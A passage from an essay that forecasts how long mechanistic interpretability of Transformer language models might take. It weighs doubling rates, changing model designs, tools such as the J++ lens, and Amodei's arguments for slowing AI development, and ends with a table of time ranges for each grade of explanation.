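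There is reason to doubt that coverage will double at a steady rate. With one doubling a year, researchers would have explained about 10% of the model after ten years and would explain the last half in the final year. Progress usually slows instead, because researchers start with the easy cases and leave the long tail of rare ones until later. In V1, on the rough estimates given earlier, the explained share has a little more than doubled in mice in about twenty years and has risen less in monkeys.

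Hiring can't sustain this growth either. With today's methods, explaining things 10,000 times as fast would take 4 million researchers instead of 400. Most of the increase would therefore have to come from AI agents or much better methods. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, but that is only one doubling in speed, and researchers would need many.

Better methods can also produce a sudden jump. Cammarata's figures for the share of readable neurons rose from 1.7% in GPT-2 in 2023 to roughly 90% in Qwen3-32B in 2026. That would be 5.7 doublings in three years, or almost two a year, but the two figures come from different models and different criteria. Researchers also made many neurons readable at once by changing their tools and their idea of what to look for, rather than by explaining neurons at an ever faster rate. The same could happen with the connections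 between neurons, but no one can predict when.

Finally, researchers could reach 100% on one measure and still be near the start on another. If Bushnaq is right that missed features do little harm to a model's predictions, researchers using a measure based on those predictions could conclude far too early that the work was nearly done.

### A moving target

The right-hand column of the table assumes that models keep growing while researchers study them. The Gemma 3 family provides some evidence for this, since its largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as its smallest. Longer reasoning also makes models more work to study, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

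The design of the models may change too. The blogger testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's neuron methods work on leading models, whose designs are secret, but expects at least some of the work to carry over, perhaps until fully recurrent networks become the norm. A recurrent network repeatedly updates an internal state with the same weights. A neuron in such a network could do one thing early in a computation and something else later, so a single description might not be enough. ARC's small recurrent networks have been hard to explain even with a few hundred parameters.

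In Ho's interview, Sequoia's Roelof Botha asked whether the work was like that of Sisyphus, since models will keep getting more complex. Ho agreed only in part. He said Goodfire had already used sparse autoencoders on R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and argued that automated descriptions improve as the language models writing them improve. Researchers now know how much sparse autoencoders can miss, so the R1 example is less reassuring. His argument about automated descriptions has held up better, since agents now describe neurons by the million.

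The Jacobian lens is a tool that carries over from one model to another. Anthropic introduced it on Claude models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens, with a public demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The original lens gives every token equal weight when it averages the effects of small changes, although some tokens are noisy enough to spoil the average. The new version sorts each layer's activations into clusters and fits a separate matrix to each cluster. It then combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the original lens. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's preliminary tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

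Neurons are even easier to reuse as a starting point, because Arora and colleagues can trace circuits through them without training a second network for each model. In both cases, researchers keep the method but have to redo most of the findings. They have less to redo when a company retrains an existing model, because they need to explain only what changed. A new design can also make a model easier to interpret. According to Cammarata, this happened in the deep layers of image networks when engineers made changes to help those layers learn.

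New models keep replacing old ones, which is a serious problem for people who want to check the newest model before its release, but a smaller one for anyone who only wants to match neuroscience. Neuroscientists got their best results with worms, flies, crabs and squid, and nobody expects them to start again with the human brain. Interpretability researchers could likewise study one open model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, for a decade, and the table's figures for a model that stays the same would then apply to them. But they might learn little about the models people use by then, and AI companies would have less reason to pay for the work.

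### What slowing development would buy

Slowing the development of AI postpones the moment when people badly need an explanation of Transformers, though it doesn't produce one any sooner. In 2025 Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could spend part of it on interpretability. He thought a lead of that length could determine whether his proposed scanner for looking inside models was ready before the most powerful models were.

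In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made a more direct case in September for slowing down. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that researchers used it to advance alignment. Interpretability would get only part of the extra effort. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, lists it as one of four areas Amodei wants to spend the time on, along with operational excellence (which includes monitoring and sandboxing), alignment, and testing and evaluation.

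Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have helped little. The models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a good argument about research on deception but a weaker one about research on mechanisms. Researchers found induction heads and the circuit for "Mary" in models much less capable than those of 2023, and they still haven't fully explained GPT-2, so a few more years with weak models could have been useful.

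Ball objects that the knowledge produced in all four areas stays inside the company. This is too strong a claim, because Anthropic publishes a good deal of its interpretability research, including the Jacobian lens. But if a company uses the extra time to study a secret model and keeps the results to itself, other researchers gain very little from the delay.

The slowdown so far has been small. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. This probably postpones dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because other companies keep working and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would therefore depend on many companies slowing down together, which his proposals for legislation and international coordination are meant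 to achieve.

A slowdown could also slow interpretability, which increasingly depends on capable agents. In the illustration, if weaker agents reduced the growth in what researchers can explain from three doublings a year to two, explaining a fixed model would take 6.7 years instead of 4.4. The added time is more than the time gained from a two-year delay. The real effect is probably smaller, since researchers would still have today's agents and haven't yet made full use of them.

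### A range for each grade

The ranges in this table are judgements, not results from a model. They are measured from December 2026 and compare Transformer research with what neuroscientists have achieved so far.

| Grade | What would count | Time needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Every connection and its strength | None | Researchers have the weights |
| Mechanism | A dozen or more tested mechanisms, each shown in several ordinary models | 2 to 5 years | Agents make repeat studies cheap, and strict tests remove false explanations |
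| Prediction | Readable descriptions that replace a large part of a model and predict at least half of what it does | 2 to 7 years | Small errors don't build up from layer to layer |
| Whole system | A full explanation of even a small general language model | 8 to 30 years, possibly never | Growth continues through the long tail of rare cases |

The range for mechanisms is short because much of the missing work is repetition. Researchers described and tested induction heads in a year or two, but they have studied most other circuits on only one task in one model. Agents can help find which of these circuits recur elsewhere. Explaining attention and MLP blocks together is harder, and the circuits for "Mary" and for verb agreement don't do this. The upper end of the range allows for that difficulty and for the possibility that Google DeepMind and Anthropic leave few people on such work.

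The prediction range is wider largely because nobody yet knows whether a model would still work if a whole layer were simulated from short descriptions of its neurons. Tigges and colleagues have simulated neurons' strong firings this way, and someone could try a whole layer in 2027. If the model still worked reasonably well, the lower end of the range would look about right. If the errors multiplied, researchers would need better descriptions or different units, and seven years might be too few. They would also have to describe what attention heads do, which the new work on neurons barely covers.

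Neuroscience will also advance in the meantime. Januszewski and Jain expect a complete map of the larval zebrafish brain, and AI agents will help neuroscientists too. But agents should help interpretability more, because they can repeat an experiment on a Transformer in minutes, while experiments on animals take weeks or months.

The range for the whole-system grade loosely follows the illustration and is very uncertain. It assumes that researchers keep studying one model. ARC's difficulties with a model of only 432 parameters are a reason to expect that the grade will be reached near the far end of the range, or never. AI systems much better than today's at judging explanations could bring the date forward by many years. There is no sensible range for explaining whichever model is the most capable at the time, because it might be replaced several times before anyone finished.
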